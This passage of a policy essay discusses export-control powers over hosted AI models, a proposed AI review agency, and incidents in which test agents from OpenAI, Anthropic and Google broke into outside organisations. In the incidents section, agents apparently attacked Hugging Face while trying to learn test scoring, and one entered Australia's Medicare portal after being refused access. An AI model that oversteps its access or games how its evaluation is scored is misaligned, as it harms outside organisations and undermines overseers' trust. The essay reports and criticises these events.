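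The letter cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second is an odd basis for the rule, because the rule also applied to a programmer in Canada.

Much depends on what counts as a "release". Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary use of a hosted model is probably not a release, because the user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that the mere possibility of access to technology is not a release, and in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it treated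 remote use of cloud software as outside the rules.

Congress also seems to have assumed that BIS lacked this power. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that in January the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to let BIS regulate remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software, where engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules still do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

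Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government: the answers themselves might be controlled technology. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some controlled items are tools for cyberattacks. This argument avoids the difficulty about release, because a user clearly receives the answer. It would support control over working attack instructions. The government would have to show that the filters could not separate dangerous answers from the rest to extend it to every answer, including a recipe or a translated letter, and that was the fact in dispute.

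A control on the weights alone would fit the law best, but it would hardly affect customers, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. It would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. Rozenshtein notes that these employees might include the researchers needed to fix the problem.

No court resolved the question. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). On 7 July, Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that Legion had dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order. An 18-day order can do a great deal of damage and still end before a judge rules on it, so the government could use the same theory again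 without having defended it.

In November BIS went further in a related field, with an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that exporters will need a licence if they know that a foreign data centre will use the chips to supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers remote access used to train or supply models for such companies. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority to impose all of these requirements, since the Remote Access Security Act has not become law.

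The new licence requirement applies to hardware that leaves the United States, so it doesn't settle whether an answer sent from an American server to a user in Toronto is an export. It does make BIS look less likely to accept a narrow reading of its powers.

### Rasser's review agency

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the main failure in June was the lack of a trusted process for testing Amazon's claim and choosing a proportionate remedy. He wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with emergency powers written for the purpose, and to give it adequate resources and protection against capture by industry. The agency would apply the same process to every developer, and allied countries could eventually recognise each other's reviews.

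One objection is that companies or politicians would come to control the agency. The history between Anthropic and the administration makes this a serious worry. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it sought limits on the use of its models, and some people saw the June order as retaliation. Rasser does not rely on that theory. He replies that companies can already exert this kind of control under the existing arrangement, because one company's unvalidated claim led the government to shut down another company's product.

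His reply shows that doing nothing is also risky, but not that an agency would be safer. If the wrong people ran it, an agency with emergency powers could do more damage than an improvised letter, because courts would be more likely to uphold its orders. The danger would depend largely on how long an emergency order lasts and who can appeal. Anthropic's later draft bill would require the government to persuade a federal judge before it can stop a model, which would be a useful check but would slow the government's response.

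By the evening of the shutdown in June, Anthropic had begun comparing the model with weaker ones, and even a small agency could have done the same. If the agency had confirmed that weaker models could do what the technique made possible, it could have ordered a better filter within a week and left the model available. If the technique had enabled something that other models could not do, the agency would have had a much stronger case for withdrawal than the one the government made public.

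### Tests that reached outside organisations

In the Fable 5 dispute, both sides worried about what a malicious user might do. The next month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test without any malicious user being involved. OpenAI's August 2026 *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, investigated independently and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

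Other developers found similar cases. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a test in May, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* on the Ukrainian-language site bzh.life. The site calls this the first known case of its kind, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's dates. TechRadar's count of disclosed cases also includes Meta.

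Irregular was the finder in one of OpenAI's cases, but an outside evaluator that builds the test environment also has some control over what the agents can reach. Government evaluators face the same problem, as AISI did when agents in one of its own tests acted against outsiders.

Such events don't fit well into a scheme that runs from development through deployment to misuse. The checks that protect outsiders, such as verifying customers and monitoring their accounts, begin with deployment, so they don't cover a model under test, which has no customers. The scheme's response to misuse is to cut off the offender and call the police, but here the "user" was the developer, which had wanted a harmless test result.

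The problem is worse because assessors often switch off safeguards on purpose, as in the uplift trial with novices. This is reasonable in a closed laboratory, but once the agents can reach the internet, it exposes outsiders to a version of the model that the developer would never sell.

Some responsibility can still be assigned when there is no misuser. The case against the developer becomes simpler, because the developer set the task, chose the safeguards and could stop the test. If an outside evaluator ran the environment, the contract should specify who checks its boundaries, who watches the agents, who can halt them, and who warns anyone they reach. A car company that tests a prototype on a public road has a driver's duties even though it has sold no cars. Similarly, a developer whose test could reach outside systems should take on the duties of deployment before the test starts.

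### The Medicare portal

After the July attacks, OpenAI began an extensive review of misbehaviour by its models and found an earlier case in Australia, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal agent was researching public spending on medicines for an evaluation. It entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files.

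The direct harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the files included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Researchers did lose access to the portal when the government took it offline.

The delay caused more anger than the intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of official emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

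In Australian dates, 88 days passed between the intrusion and the shutdown of the portal:

54 days until OpenAI had documented it + 29 days until the email + 5 days until the shutdown = 88 days.

OpenAI therefore accounts for 83 of the 88 days. The difficulty of the search might explain the 54 days, since the company was reviewing billions of agent runs. The 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. They exceed even California's 15-day limit, although an incident this small would not have counted under that law.

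The Australian government also had trouble passing on the warning. Services Australia rated the incident as low in impact, and the Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear of it until 19 September. An adviser suggested informing the institute early the next week, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The low rating was correct as a measure of damage, but it did not reflect that an agent had continued after the site refused it access. Under the American definition of a control incident, published a month later, that behaviour would have mattered even without damage.

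Services Australia's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Coordinated disclosure normally includes a period of silence until a flaw is fixed. But the portal had already been offline for three days, so secrecy did much less to protect it than to shield the two organisations from questions. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public the following week. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that he criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also examine why government systems failed to detect the breach.

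In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he accepted that the company "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner" and said it had learned to give notice even with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites. Marles had earlier described the agents' visits to other government sites as "entirely normal".

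Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. This is sensible, because criminals can use agents too and will not tell site owners afterwards. But it does not reduce OpenAI's responsibility for its own agent. One company can monitor its agents on every site they visit, while thousands of site owners would each have to prepare separately.

At the time of the hearing, the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. It was also considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. The government now plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

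### Different standards of proof for warnings and shutdowns

The American government restricted Fable 5 without enough checking, within about a day of Amazon's call and before anyone had publicly tested the claim against other models. OpenAI waited too long to tell the portal's owner about the Medicare incident, spending at least 29 days checking it first. Both mistakes are easier to avoid if warnings require less proof than restrictions.

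As with OpenAI's precautions over Astra, a measure is justified only if the probability of danger exceeds the measure's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that an early warning would cost its recipient $20,000 in staff time and prevent a loss of $1 million. The sender should give the warning if the danger is more than 2% likely to be real. If withdrawing a popular model would cost its users $50 million and prevent a loss of $100 million, the probability has to exceed 50%. When OpenAI wrote up the incident in August, its evidence was already well past the standard for a warning. It is doubtful that the evidence against Fable 5 met the standard for withdrawal.

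If the standard for warnings is low, recipients may get too many. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, but the burden on each is modest if it receives warnings only about its own systems.

A reporting deadline would fix only part of this. It would have shortened the Medicare delay, but the government heard about Fable 5 almost immediately and still had no procedure for judging the claim. A deadline would not have helped Hugging Face much either, because the company discovered the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Developers whose tests can reach the internet need to monitor them while they run.

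Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that the new Democratic majorities in the US Congress plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A business group, the Leadership Now Project, has proposed mandatory incident reporting and government authority to halt models that pose a catastrophic risk. That authority would give officials a clearer legal basis than an export-control letter, but Congress would still have to decide how much evidence they need to use it.
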